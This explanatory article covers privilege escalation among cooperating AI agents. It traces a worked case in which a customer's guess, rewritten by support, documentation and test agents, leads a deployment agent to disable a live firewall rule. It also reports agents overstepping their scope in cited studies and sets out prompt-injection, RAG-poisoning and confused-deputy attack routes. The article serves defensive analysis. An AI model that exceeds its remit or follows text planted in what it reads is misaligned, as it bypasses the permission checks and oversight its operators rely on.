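# Horizontal privilege escalation between AI agents that share context

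## What are AI agents, their permissions and their shared context?

Horizontal privilege escalation between AI agents occurs when one agent uses another agent's permissions by writing something that the other agent reads. The first agent doesn't need to steal a password, because the second agent carries out the action with its own permissions. Privilege escalation is an old term in computer security, but it takes a new form with language models because they act on text, and agents that work together share a lot of text.

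### Agents, context windows and credentials

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, within permissions that somebody has granted it. A tool is any function that ordinary software offers to the model, such as searching a company's files or running a command on a server. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe an agent system as a model together with its tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. Such a system can pursue a loose goal, such as the guidance's example of keeping a server's downtime low, without a person directing each step. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of the job.

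Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a website is slow. A program called the agent framework sends the model the request and a list of the available tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and the values to run it with, for instance to read the last hour of the server's log. The framework runs the tool, adds the log to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. The model then picks another tool or writes its answer.

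*Managing context in long-run agentic applications*, an April 2026 article by engineers at the messaging company Slack, explains that interfaces to language models are stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one request to the next unless the framework sends it again. The text the model receives when it works out its next step is its context window, which has a maximum size. It holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the results of earlier tool calls and the contents of any files or messages the agent has opened. The model has only this text and what it learned in training to work from, so anyone who can get text into an agent's context window has a chance to influence what the agent does next.

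Tools that give access to anything valuable also need credentials. An agent proves its identity to a service with a secret key or a token, and the service looks up what that identity may do. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise developers to give every agent its own identity and keys. They warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, share between agents or protect badly. When an engineer says that an agent "may not" restart a server, they usually mean that the server will refuse a restart request made with that agent's credentials. The server checks who is asking and what they are asking for, but not what the agent read beforehand.

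### Prompt injection

Some of the text in a context window comes from people the agent's owner has no reason to trust. Prompt injection is text that somebody plants in what a model reads so that the model will follow it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives a mild example. A recruiter asks a model to score a CV against a job's requirements, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV that orders the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may treat the hidden line as an instruction.

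Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web page field that expects, say, a name. Engineers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name to the database separately so that it can never run the name as a command. David C argues that a language model does not allow this separation. It receives a single sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next one.

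Developers use labels instead. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe how tags divide the stream into roles, so that one stretch counts as the user's words and another as a tool's output. Developers intend some roles to have more authority than others. The model may use information from a web page that arrives as tool output, for example, but should never follow instructions in it. However, the model still receives the labels and the web page in one stream, and it has to learn in training to treat the roles differently. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

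The single stream is a design choice that could change. In *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), researchers trained two versions each of two small open models. One version received the system prompt, the user's input and the model's own replies as one joined text, and the other received them in separate streams. The separate-stream versions resisted prompt injection better, even though their training included no attacks. The models had only 4 and 7 billion parameters, so the result is promising but not yet a remedy that companies could deploy. *SoK* (2026), an October study of possible injection attacks, reports broad agreement that the problem can be contained but not solved.

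### Privilege escalation and least privilege

Privilege escalation means gaining access to resources or actions that a system's rules are supposed to withhold. It can be vertical or horizontal.

In vertical privilege escalation, someone gains the rights of a more powerful account. An ordinary user of a shared Linux computer can work with their own files, while the administrator account, known as root, can read and change nearly everything on the machine. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a Linux flaw nicknamed Copy Fail to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively using. According to The Hacker News (2026), the flaw was nine years old and could let a local user with no special rights become root. Such flaws are fairly common, and UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists several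 more from the same month.

In horizontal privilege escalation, an intruder stays at the same privilege level but reaches something that belongs to someone else. For example, a bank's website might show each customer's statements at a web address containing the account number. A customer who changes one digit could then open a stranger's statements, because the site checks that the visitor is a customer but not that the account is theirs. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint advisory from CISA, the US National Security Agency and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, uses "horizontal" for this situation, in which a user accesses other users' data without a change in privilege level.

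The missing check in the bank example is common, and CISA and its partners consider it hard to prevent after a product has left its developers, because every application has its own rules about who owns what and no off-the-shelf security function can supply them. They link this family of flaws to a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files from one US organisation. (They do not sort their cases into horizontal and vertical, so the figure shows the scale of the whole family.)

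The usual way to limit the damage is least privilege, the rule that every user and program should have only the access its job requires. The computer scientist Jerome Saltzer formulated it in 1974, and security agencies now apply it to AI agents with little change. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. They recommend giving an agent the narrowest permissions that still let it do its task, and credentials that expire when the task is complete. They also recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what passes between them.

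That last recommendation creates extra work. A single agent can keep all its notes in one context window, but if a team divides the job among five agents, each starts without the others' findings, and somebody has to decide what each one should read.

### Shared context in two real designs

Shared context is any content that one agent writes and another reads, such as files, tickets, stored memory, messages or summaries. Two published designs illustrate how much can depend on it.

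The first comes from Slack's security engineers, who use agents to investigate security alerts. Their May 2025 prototype was little more than a 300-word prompt. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents*, from December 2025, reports that the prototype sometimes produced excellent insights and sometimes reached hasty conclusions, and that rewording the prompt helped only somewhat. So the engineers split the investigation into separate model calls, each with its own instructions and tools. A Director agent asks questions. Four Expert agents answer them from their own data sources, which cover access, cloud infrastructure, source code and threat intelligence. A Critic agent then scores how credible the Experts' findings are.

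These agents coordinate through a shared journal. The Director writes short entries in it, each labelled as a decision, observation, finding, question, action or hypothesis. The journaling tool only stamps each entry with the time and the stage of the investigation and adds it to the list. Every agent in the investigation then receives the current journal in its prompt, along with guidance on how to interpret it. The Critic produces two more shared documents, a scored review of the findings and a timeline of the most credible events. Apart from these three documents, no message history passes from one agent run to the next.

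Slack's engineers published an edited journal from a real investigation into an alert about the loading of a kernel module, which is code that runs at the core of an operating system. At 09:35:15 the Director recorded a preliminary assessment that the alert was a false alarm. At 09:40:47 it recorded that all four Experts agreed. They were right, since a developer had installed a package. But any Expert that ran in the five minutes between had the Director's preliminary assessment in its prompt, so it is hard to know how independent the four opinions were. The engineers write that too much sharing between agents encourages confirmation bias, while too little produces a disconnected investigation.

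The Critic exists partly because agents write down many things that are wrong. It reviewed 170,000 findings and scored slightly more than a quarter of them below the threshold for "plausible". At Slack, an investigation ends in a report for the security staff, so a person can still catch a bad finding before anyone acts on it.

Coding agents act on what they read much more directly. Vasilopoulos (2026), in *Codified Context*, describes the construction of a multiplayer simulation with about 108,000 lines of code. Vasilopoulos, whose main background is in chemistry, directed the work over 70 days of part-time development, and the coding agent Claude Code generated all of the code. Each session with the agent began with no memory of the previous ones, so the project's knowledge had to live in files:

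- A "constitution" of roughly 660 lines, with the project's conventions and known pitfalls, loads into every session.
- Specifications for 19 specialist agents load when a task calls for one of them.
- Another 34 files, most of them documents on a single subsystem, stay in storage until an agent looks something up.

Together these files come to about 26,000 lines, nearly a quarter of the length of the program. The AI also wrote and updated the subsystem documents, at Vasilopoulos's direction, so agents in later sessions relied on text from agents in earlier ones.

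Vasilopoulos calls this documentation "load-bearing". In one case study, a 283-line document explains that the simulation stores permanent player data on disk and temporary data in memory. Code that writes to the wrong place corrupts the player's progress without any obvious error. The document came up in 74 sessions over four weeks, and the project had no bugs in its save system during that time. On at least two other occasions, a document was out of date. One still referred to data fields that the project had replaced, so an agent routed the combat calculations through the abandoned part of the program. The new code looked correct, and the mistake was found only in testing.

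Vasilopoulos concludes that agents "trust documentation absolutely". "Absolutely" is a strong word for a study of one developer's experience on one project, with no comparison group. Still, an out-of-date document was enough to change what an agent built, without anyone attacking the system.

Teams share context despite these risks partly because a new agent run starts with no knowledge of the project. Without written context, a person has to explain the project again or the agent has to work it out from the source files. Passing along the complete history does not scale either. An investigation at Slack can involve hundreds of model requests and megabytes of output, and as a context window fills up, costs and delays grow and the quality of the answers drops. A short document that many agents read avoids these problems with little upkeep. Vasilopoulos spent one to two hours a week maintaining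 all of the project's documents.

Sharing context also makes specialisation affordable. Slack's engineers use low-cost models to search through large amounts of data and reserve the most expensive model for the Director. This saves money because the Director reads only a condensed version of what the others found, not all the raw evidence.

A company might run two agents in separate domains, where a domain is a set of resources and actions under one responsibility. The documentation agent is allowed to write the company's technical documentation but not to access its infrastructure, the servers and networks its products run on. The deployment agent reads that documentation and is allowed to change the live infrastructure.

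## How can a documentation agent end up changing infrastructure?

Suppose the company also runs a support agent, which summarises tickets that customers file on a public web page, and a test agent, which checks whether the documented procedures work. Together with the documentation agent and the deployment agent, they look after a service that lets customers upload files. The documentation includes runbooks, which are written instructions for operating the service, such as what to do when uploads fail.

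| Agent | Reads | Writes | What else it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Public tickets, documentation | Ticket summaries | Nothing |
| Documentation agent | Ticket summaries | Documentation, including runbooks | Nothing |
| Test agent | Documentation | Test reports | Run tests in a separate test environment |
| Deployment agent | Documentation, test reports | Nothing that the others read | Change the live infrastructure |

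An agent's direct authority is the set of actions its own permissions allow, listed in the last two columns of its row. The design follows least privilege fairly well. The support agent can't edit a runbook, and the servers would reject a firewall change from any agent except the deployment agent.

### From a customer's guess to a firewall change

A customer's uploads keep failing, so the customer writes in a ticket, "I think your new firewall rule is blocking our uploads, because a colleague got one through while it was off." (A firewall filters network traffic to the servers.) The guess is wrong. The company's engineers did switch the rule off for an hour, but the colleague's upload worked because the file was small.

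The support agent reads the whole ticket and writes: "New firewall rule blocks uploads. Workaround: switch the rule off." Its permissions allow it to write this summary. But the summary leaves out "I think" and the mention of the colleague, so a second-hand guess now looks like a diagnosis.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how often models lose a similar caveat. The notes in the study described an action as authorised, with the caveat that nobody had verified the authorisation. Models that summarised the notes lost the caveat completely in 10 to 13% of their outputs, and models that compressed them for long-term memory lost it in 36 to 90%. Hu then chained a summariser, a memory compressor and a monitor, which is a model that approves or refuses the action. Three different monitors approved at most 5% of the risky actions when the caveat was in place. When the notes had first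 passed through the summariser and compressor, the monitors approved 57 to 81%, even with no attacker involved.

The models in that chain were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 may well do better. Losing the caveat was only part of the problem. When Hu substituted a better summariser, the wording about verification survived 98% of the time instead of 59%, but the monitors still approved 43 to 48% of the risky actions.

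Next, the documentation agent reads the summary, but never sees the ticket. It adds a line to the runbook: "If uploads fail, switch off the upload firewall rule and retry." The agent is allowed to edit documentation, so the system accepts the change. The new line doesn't mention that the advice came from a customer, or that only one customer had the problem. It also turns a description into an instruction. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same change in an agent's long-term memory, where something the agent read on an outside page can come back as a confirmed procedure. Removing suspicious commands from the original page doesn't prevent this, because the harm comes from the authority the text gains when the agent rewrites it.

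The test agent then tries the runbook. It switches off the rule in the test environment, uploads a small file and reports that the procedure works. Its permissions cover all of this. The upload would also have worked with the rule on, but the agent never tried that, and its report leaves out the size of the file.

Three weeks later a disk fills up, uploads fail and an alarm goes off. The deployment agent now has the alarm, the runbook and the test report in its context window. The runbook and the test report agree, so the agent tells the firewall to switch off the rule on the live servers. The agent's credentials are valid, so the firewall makes the change. Nothing in the context window shows that both documents come from one customer's guess. The uploads still fail, and the servers now accept the traffic that the rule blocked.

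Longer chains can distort a claim further. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed unsupported claims through five successive agents. They asked each agent to write a "verified summary" for the next one, but gave it nothing to verify the claim with. When the five agents ran on five different models, only 31% of the final versions kept their original meaning, while 29% had gained details and 21% contradicted the original. With the same model at every stage, 63% kept their meaning. These models were smaller still, at 4 to 8 billion parameters, and an automatic classifier judged the changes. The customer's guess passed through only three agents on its way to the deployment agent and kept its meaning fairly well, but it lost the information that would have let a reader doubt it.

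### Reach

A list of permissions doesn't reveal this path, because it covers only what each agent may do itself. Reach also counts what an agent might bring about through others. To work it out, draw an arrow from agent a to agent b whenever a writes something that b reads. The reach of a is its own direct authority plus the direct authority of every agent that you can get to from a by following arrows:

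reach(a) = direct(a) ∪ direct(b₁) ∪ direct(b₂) ∪ …

Here b₁, b₂ and so on are the agents at the end of some path from a, and ∪ combines the sets of actions.

The example has five arrows. One runs from the support agent to the documentation agent, for the ticket summaries. Three run from the documentation agent to the support, test and deployment agents, for the documentation. The last runs from the test agent to the deployment agent, for the test reports.

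| Agent | Agents it can influence | Its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Documentation, test, deployment | Everything that any of the four may do |
| Documentation agent | Support, test, deployment | Everything that any of the four may do |
| Test agent | Deployment | Running tests, writing reports, changing live infrastructure |
| Deployment agent | None | Changing live infrastructure |

So only one of the four agents has direct authority over the infrastructure, but the other three can change it indirectly. A customer can too, since the support agent reads whatever anyone writes in a ticket.

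Indirect paths are easy to overlook. If the company stopped the deployment agent from reading documentation, no agent's reach would change, because the documentation agent could still influence the test agent, whose reports the deployment agent reads.

Reach is close to what Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, calls effective autonomy. Both connect two agents when one can write to a resource that the other can read. A direct messaging channel counts as a connection in both directions, since an agent that hands out a task also reads the reply. But Parisel also scores each connection by how far apart the agents' resources are in the organisation and how sensitive they are, and leaves out connections that score below a threshold chosen by the security team. In Parisel's worked example, one agent requests the release of something and another decides on the request. They write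 to each other through two queues, but only the connection from the requester to the decider scores high enough to stay in the graph. Keeping every connection is fine with four agents, but in a large company it would probably put nearly everything within every agent's reach.

Parisel warns that effective autonomy describes a worst case, and so does reach. An arrow means that text can get from one agent to another, but the receiver may ignore it. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses three separate structures to show who can send messages to whom, whose signatures can authorise an action, and who can request the action from a tool. In this model, a message grants neither approval nor access to tools.

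One of their experiments also suggests that the shape of the path is a poor guide to how likely an action is. The researchers compared two routes along which agents could rewrite a claim before it reached an agent that could take a protected action. With GPT-5.4, the last agent acted on false claims 33 percentage points less often on the first route than on the second. With Llama 4 Maverick, it did so about 7 points more often on the first route. The comparison used only 30 tasks, so the smaller difference could be noise, but the route that was much safer with GPT-5.4 was still no safer with Llama 4 Maverick. A security team can use reach to decide which connections to examine, but it would have to test its own agents to learn how often false claims get through.

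### Attack, mistake or overreach

The customer in the example made an honest mistake, but an outsider who wanted the firewall rule removed could have filed almost the same ticket on purpose. They might hide instructions in it, as in the prompt injection examples above, but a plausible false report could be enough. Either way, the same agents would handle the ticket with the same permissions and produce the same result.

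Mistakes can also start inside the system. The documentation agent might misread a summary, or a runbook that was correct when written might be wrong now because the servers have changed. Vasilopoulos's coding agents built on an abandoned part of a program only because of an outdated page.

An agent can also exceed its remit while pursuing its task. Suppose the company tells the documentation agent to reduce the number of repeat tickets about uploads, and the agent concludes that the firewall rule causes them. It can't change the rule, but it can write a runbook page that gets the deployment agent to change it. The problem is that an agent responsible for documentation has made a decision about infrastructure, even though no outsider manipulated it and the page may contain no factual errors.

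In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) assumes agents that are "benign but fallible", which fits these cases because none requires an agent that wants to do harm. In a small experiment with GPT-5.1, Goel gave an agent a task that needed only tools for reading and writing files. In 4 of 10 runs, the agent used a more powerful tool that runs commands on the computer. This was a single agent overusing its own tools, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents that work through others.

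The cause matters most when a company chooses a defence. A filter for malicious text might catch a planted instruction, but it would miss an outdated runbook, which contains nothing malicious. Fact-checking would help with the outdated runbook but do little about a documentation agent that oversteps its remit by writing an accurate page. Limiting what documentation can cause the deployment agent to do would apply in every case.

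### Facts, instructions and code

The deployment agent in the example followed an instruction. Suppose the page had only stated that the upload firewall rule was no longer in use. A deployment agent assigned to clear out old rules might still have removed it, because it believed the page and not because anyone told it to remove that rule. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents wouldn't prevent this, and documentation is of little use to an agent that refuses to believe it.

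Instructions to the model are harder to police in a runbook than on a web page or in a CV, where they would be out of place, because a runbook is made of instructions that the deployment agent is supposed to follow. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), who ran such a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommend in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* that runbooks be treated as a source of the agent's decision-making logic and that engineers review changes to them as they would changes to code.

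Sometimes the text is itself code. A runbook may contain a command that the deployment agent copies and runs. A file that the documentation agent edits may also serve as configuration, which an automated pipeline loads onto the servers without any model having to accept or act on the text. Goel points out that such pipelines amplify privileges, because an agent confined to a restricted environment can start a workflow that runs with production credentials. In Goel's experiment, the agent followed instructions planted in project files in 9 of 10 runs, and scripts that it ran through a pipeline leaked secrets in all 10. These rates come from one model in a deliberately unprotected set-up, so they show only that both routes can work.

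The same content can move from one of these roles to another. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes how an observation can become evidence, then an instruction, then a standing policy and finally the authority to use a tool. The customer's guess became a fact in the ticket summary and then an instruction in the runbook. If an engineer later automated the runbook, the guess would become code.

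Chen and colleagues also distinguish permission to store text from permission for that text to influence an action. The company in the example allowed the documentation agent to store runbooks. It never considered whether a customer's ticket, after two rewrites, may direct a change to the firewall, because the permission system had no place to record such a decision.

### How realistic is the example?

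MAESTRO is a method for finding threats to multi-agent systems. Its *Worked Example* resembles this case and draws on the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. The example analyses a hypothetical system in which a code review agent, an infrastructure agent and a deployment agent take a proposed code change through to the live service. Each agent has its own permissions, and the agents look up company policies and runbooks as they work.

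In the main attack, an outsider hides instructions in the comments of a code change. The code review agent approves the change and sends its approval through a message queue. The infrastructure agent then prepares a staging environment, a copy of the live system for final checks, and the deployment agent later releases the malicious code with its own valid credentials. MAESTRO calls this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The deployment agent cannot tell a genuine approval from a manipulated one unless it checks independently.

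In another MAESTRO scenario, the infrastructure agent mistakenly invents a firewall rule that opens an unusual port. The rule becomes part of an approved plan and stays in place for weeks, until an outsider finds the open port. In a third scenario, an attacker publishes a compromised software library, and the code review agent accepts it partly because its documentation looks normal. MAESTRO's list of threats includes outside attackers, compromised agents and mistaken model output, but not an agent that oversteps its task on its own.

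The MAESTRO system has no documentation agent; its agents read runbooks but don't write them. Real products do have agents like the documentation agent in the running example, though. An August 2026 version of ServiceNow's *Incident knowledge article AI agent* uses an incident to draft an article for a company's knowledge base, then publishes it once a user approves.

In D'Antonio and Xie's system at AWS, one agent read incoming tickets, looked up the runbook and advised the engineers on duty. When a ticket closed, another agent compared the advice with what had solved the problem and suggested changes to the runbook, which the first agent would consult for later tickets. Over 17 weeks and 232 incidents, the documentation grew from about 61,000 words to 82,000. One suggested step involved checking a log file that didn't exist. The agent had generalised from another service's runbook, and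 a human reviewer rejected the suggestion. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting the agent read its own feedback directly, because that feedback can lead it to bad solutions.

Their agents left the repairs to people, but commercial products now make changes themselves. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which handles incidents on the company's cloud, uses its knowledge base and memory of past incidents to decide on a fix. Microsoft blocks deletions and some other commands, but the agent can change any resource that its permissions cover. AWS sells a similar Ops Agent that can start an investigation from a ticket and use a team's runbooks. It also posts its findings to ticketing systems. If the deployment agent in the example posted its findings this way and the support agent read them, the deployment agent could influence the support agent, and every agent could then influence every other.

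The largest difference from the running example is that a person usually has to approve at least one step. ServiceNow's agent needs approval before it publishes, and AWS's needs approval before it changes infrastructure. Microsoft's agent has a Review mode, in which a person approves each change, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent makes changes without approval. Microsoft suggests starting with Review and switching once the team is confident. The complete path from ticket to firewall is therefore open only if a company removes or neglects the approvals at both ends, which is possible with these products but isn't how their makers advise customers to start.

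Human approval is only as reliable as the information the reviewer sees. The reviewer at AWS could recognise that a log file didn't exist. In MAESTRO's main attack, a human also approves the release, after seeing that the code review agent has approved it and that the staging environment is healthy. Microsoft's documentation describes an alarm at 3:47 a.m., for which the agent proposes a restart, citing a similar problem that a restart fixed before. An engineer who received the deployment agent's request at that hour would see failing uploads, a runbook that recommends switching off the rule and a report that the procedure had passed its test.

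## When does influence over another agent count as privilege escalation?

Every agent in the running example stayed within its permissions, so one could ask whether any privileges escalated. A similar question arose in computer security in the 1970s, after a program destroyed a company's billing records without breaking any access rule.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare let it write to any file there, including the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and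 the compiler overwrote the bills.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to its own directory, but some people might have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, and no way to specify which one to use.

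Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Miller, Yee and Shapiro point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that the compiler was supposed to have access to the billing directory, but it used that access for the wrong purpose.

The deployment agent is in the same position as the compiler. The company gave it authority over the firewall, and it takes directions from text that others wrote. At Tymshare, a customer chose the file and the compiler used its own permission to open it. In the running example, the documentation agent chose the firewall rule and the deployment agent used its own permission to switch it off. The company had decided that the documentation agent should not change infrastructure, but that agent can now do so through the deployment agent. This is the case for calling it an escalation, even though each permission check gave the right answer.

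### Do capabilities solve the problem?

Miller and colleagues trace the problem partly to ambient authority, which is authority that a program uses without selecting it. Tymshare's compiler, for example, requested a file by name without specifying which permission to use, and the operating system checked whether any of the compiler's permissions allowed the access.

The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a particular object and carries permission to use it. In Hardy's version, the customer hands the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it, and so cannot make the compiler write to it. The compiler uses a separate capability for its statistics.

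Some designers of agent software promise the same result. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026), which presents a framework called Skillware, states that replacing ambient authority with capabilities eliminates the confused deputy vulnerability. Suppose the company tries this by giving the deployment agent, for each alarm, capabilities for only the objects that the alarm concerns, here the upload servers and their firewall rules. A misleading runbook could then no longer lead the agent to delete the customer database. But a faulty firewall rule is one possible reason for failed uploads, so the agent has a capability for that rule. The documentation agent doesn't need to supply one, because the deployment agent reads the runbook, picks the rule and uses the capability it already has.

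*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proved that capabilities can't prevent every confused deputy attack. The proof uses a very small programming language designed for the purpose. In one example, a trusted program copies a value from a place where an adversary can write to a protected place where the adversary can't. In another, the adversary controls only a yes-or-no value, and the trusted program writes 41 or 42 to the protected place depending on that value. In both examples, the program already had the capability to write to the protected place, and the adversary influenced what it wrote without ever naming that place.

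They also worked out when capabilities are enough. Roughly, the trusted program must never hold a capability for anything the adversary wants to change, unless someone has deliberately exempted that part of the program. They concede that hardly any useful program could meet this condition. For example, a deployment agent with no capabilities for the infrastructure would be safe but couldn't deploy anything.

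Supporters of capabilities know about this limit. In July 2026 Alan Karp asked on a mailing list, in the thread *Confused deputy*, whether anyone had proved that a capability system rules the problem out. William Leslie replied that a deputy can always put its capabilities in a table and let a client choose one. Mark Miller, first author of *Capability Myths Demolished*, added that a deputy is safe if it identifies objects only by the capabilities it receives, but that many normal programs don't do this. An agent that reads a runbook in English doesn't identify objects only by capabilities either.

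More detailed capabilities narrow the gap. *DelegateGuard* (2026) attaches a holder, a purpose and a set of allowed destinations to each capability. However, if the purpose is "restore uploads", switching off the rule seems to fit it, because the runbook presents that as the way to restore them. So capabilities limit the damage a misled agent can do and stop outsiders from naming a target they have no right to, but they do not eliminate the confused deputy when an agent chooses among its own permissions after reading someone else's text.

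### A definition based on the user's request

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define escalation by what the task requires. A user makes a request q. T_q is the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it. As the system works, it passes through states S₀, S₁ and so on up to Sₙ, and in each state an agent a may produce a set of actions Tₐ. An action τ is either a call to a tool or a message to another agent, including the exact values or wording. Agent a escalates in state Sᵢ if

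τ ∈ Tₐ and τ ∉ T_q

for at least one action τ. In other words, the agent did something that the request didn't need.

In the running example, the alarm about failed uploads takes the place of the user's request. The disk is full, so T_q contains the steps that free space. Switching off a firewall rule isn't one of them, so the deployment agent escalated, even though it had permission to switch off the rule.

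Ji and colleagues then derive five attack vectors from the places where an adversary could interfere. One is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an agent searches a database for passages relevant to its task.

| Vector | What the adversary controls | A counterpart in the company |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user's request | A malicious user asks the deployment agent to remove the rule |
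| Indirect prompt injection | The result of a tool call | The support agent opens a ticket with hidden instructions |
| RAG poisoning | The passages an agent retrieves | The deployment agent's search returns a planted runbook page |
| Confused deputy | A message from one agent to another | An agent messages the deployment agent and asks for the change |
| Untrusted agent | An agent from a third party | A downloaded agent makes unauthorised changes with its own tools |

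They use "confused deputy" only for direct messages between agents, as in their demonstration of a search agent that gets a smart lock agent to open a door. The documentation agent only writes a page, which the deployment agent finds three weeks later. That is closer to the third vector, but the two agents have the relationship Hardy described.

Under this strict definition, even reading a log that turns out to be irrelevant counts as an escalation by the deployment agent. The minimal set is also unclear when two repairs are equally good, such as deleting old files and enlarging the disk. And the definition identifies the agent that took the unnecessary action, here the deployment agent, but not the agent whose text led to it.

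Ji and colleagues themselves state a more basic limit: only an oracle, an imaginary source of correct answers, knows T_q. An engineer can say after the incident that the disk was the problem, but the deployment agent has to act before anyone knows that.

They also assume that agents escalate only when adversarial input prompts them to, so they don't set out to defend against honest errors or agents that overstep on their own. The definition doesn't require an adversary, though, so the customer's honest mistake still fits it.

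Agents sometimes overstep without an attacker's involvement. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduced a benchmark of harmless requests that an agent can complete without exceeding its scope. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the benchmark has 500 scenarios and covers about 7,500 runs. When the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. *SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four coding agents and five models. SNARE generates scenarios designed to provoke this behaviour, so the everyday rate is probably well below one in five. The result is still far too high for a company to assume that escalation happens only when there is an attacker.

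*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on whose instruction led to an action. Under this framework, deleting a file can be legitimate when an authorised user asked for it and a violation when the instruction came from a web page. An action counts as the result of an indirect prompt injection only if the instruction came from an unauthorised source and the action doesn't serve the user's task. This handles planted commands well, but it is less helpful when the runbook contains no instruction and wrongly states that a rule is no longer in use. The framework also needs an oracle, in this case one that identifies which text the agent was following. A team can get some of that information by changing the text and checking whether the agent acts differently.

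### A counterfactual test

The idea of comparing what happens with and without somebody's input has a long history in security. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let w be the full sequence of commands that everyone has entered, and let p_G(w) be the same sequence after deleting the commands of group G. Write wᵤ for what user u sees at the end. Group G doesn't interfere with a second group if

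wᵤ = p_G(w)ᵤ

for every possible sequence w and every user u in the second group.

The same comparison works for the documentation agent and the deployment agent, with privileged actions in place of what a user sees. Let D(q, s, d) be the privileged actions that the deployment agent takes, where q is the request, s is everything else that the documentation agent can't affect, such as the state of the servers, and d is the text that the documentation agent wrote. Keep q and s fixed and replace d with another text d′ that the agent could have written. If

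D(q, s, d) ≠ D(q, s, d′)

then the documentation agent has influence over privileged actions.

Influence alone doesn't count as escalation, because the company keeps documentation so that other agents will use it. Dongol (2026) makes this point in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* with the example of an agent that pays invoices. The agent has to pay the amount on the invoice, so whoever writes the invoice influences the payment. Strict noninterference would forbid that influence, and the agent couldn't do its job.

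The test therefore needs a second condition, that the documentation agent was not entitled to decide the matter that changed. Rajani and colleagues' definition of a confused deputy attack is similar. It excludes cases where the adversary can't affect the result or could have produced it directly, and it exempts influence that the deputy accepts on purpose. Tymshare's customers, for example, could legitimately affect the bill by submitting a longer program, but not by choosing what to write in the billing file.

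The firewall change meets both conditions. Without the new line in the runbook, the deployment agent would presumably have looked for another cause and found the full disk. Nobody had authorized the documentation agent to decide when the firewall should be off. The change was therefore an escalation, even though the customer and every agent acted in good faith. If the deployment agent would have switched off the rule regardless of what the runbook said, the change would have been its own mistake.

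### Running the test

A team could run the comparison in a copy of the live system, with tools that record each request and return realistic results without changing anything real.

1. The people responsible for the infrastructure write down which matters the documentation may decide. They do this before they see any results.
2. The team chooses an alarm and fixes the state of the servers, the deployment agent's instructions and the version of the model.
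3. It prepares pairs of pages that differ in one respect, such as the runbook with and without the new line.
4. It runs the system many times with each page and records every privileged action, including the exact values.
5. It compares how often each action occurs and checks any difference against the list from the first step.

People have to write the list. As Mellafe Zuvic (2026) explains for payment agents in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, if a model can write or extend the rules for its own actions, text that corrupts an action can also corrupt the rule.

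The team must also rerun the test agent for every version of the runbook, because the test agent's report depends on the runbook. If the team kept the old report, it would miss the influence that the runbook has through that report.

Because models can act differently on identical input, one run with each page isn't enough. The team can measure this variation by splitting the runs with the original page into two groups and comparing them. If the agent switches off the rule in 1 of 50 runs with the original page and 40 of 50 with the new one, chance is a very poor explanation for the difference.

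A log of the real incident can't replace this comparison, because it would show a firewall change after the agent read a runbook, but not what the agent would have done with a different runbook. A list of forbidden actions doesn't help much either, because switching off the firewall rule is sometimes right. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the general point that forbidding certain behaviours can't capture security properties of this kind.

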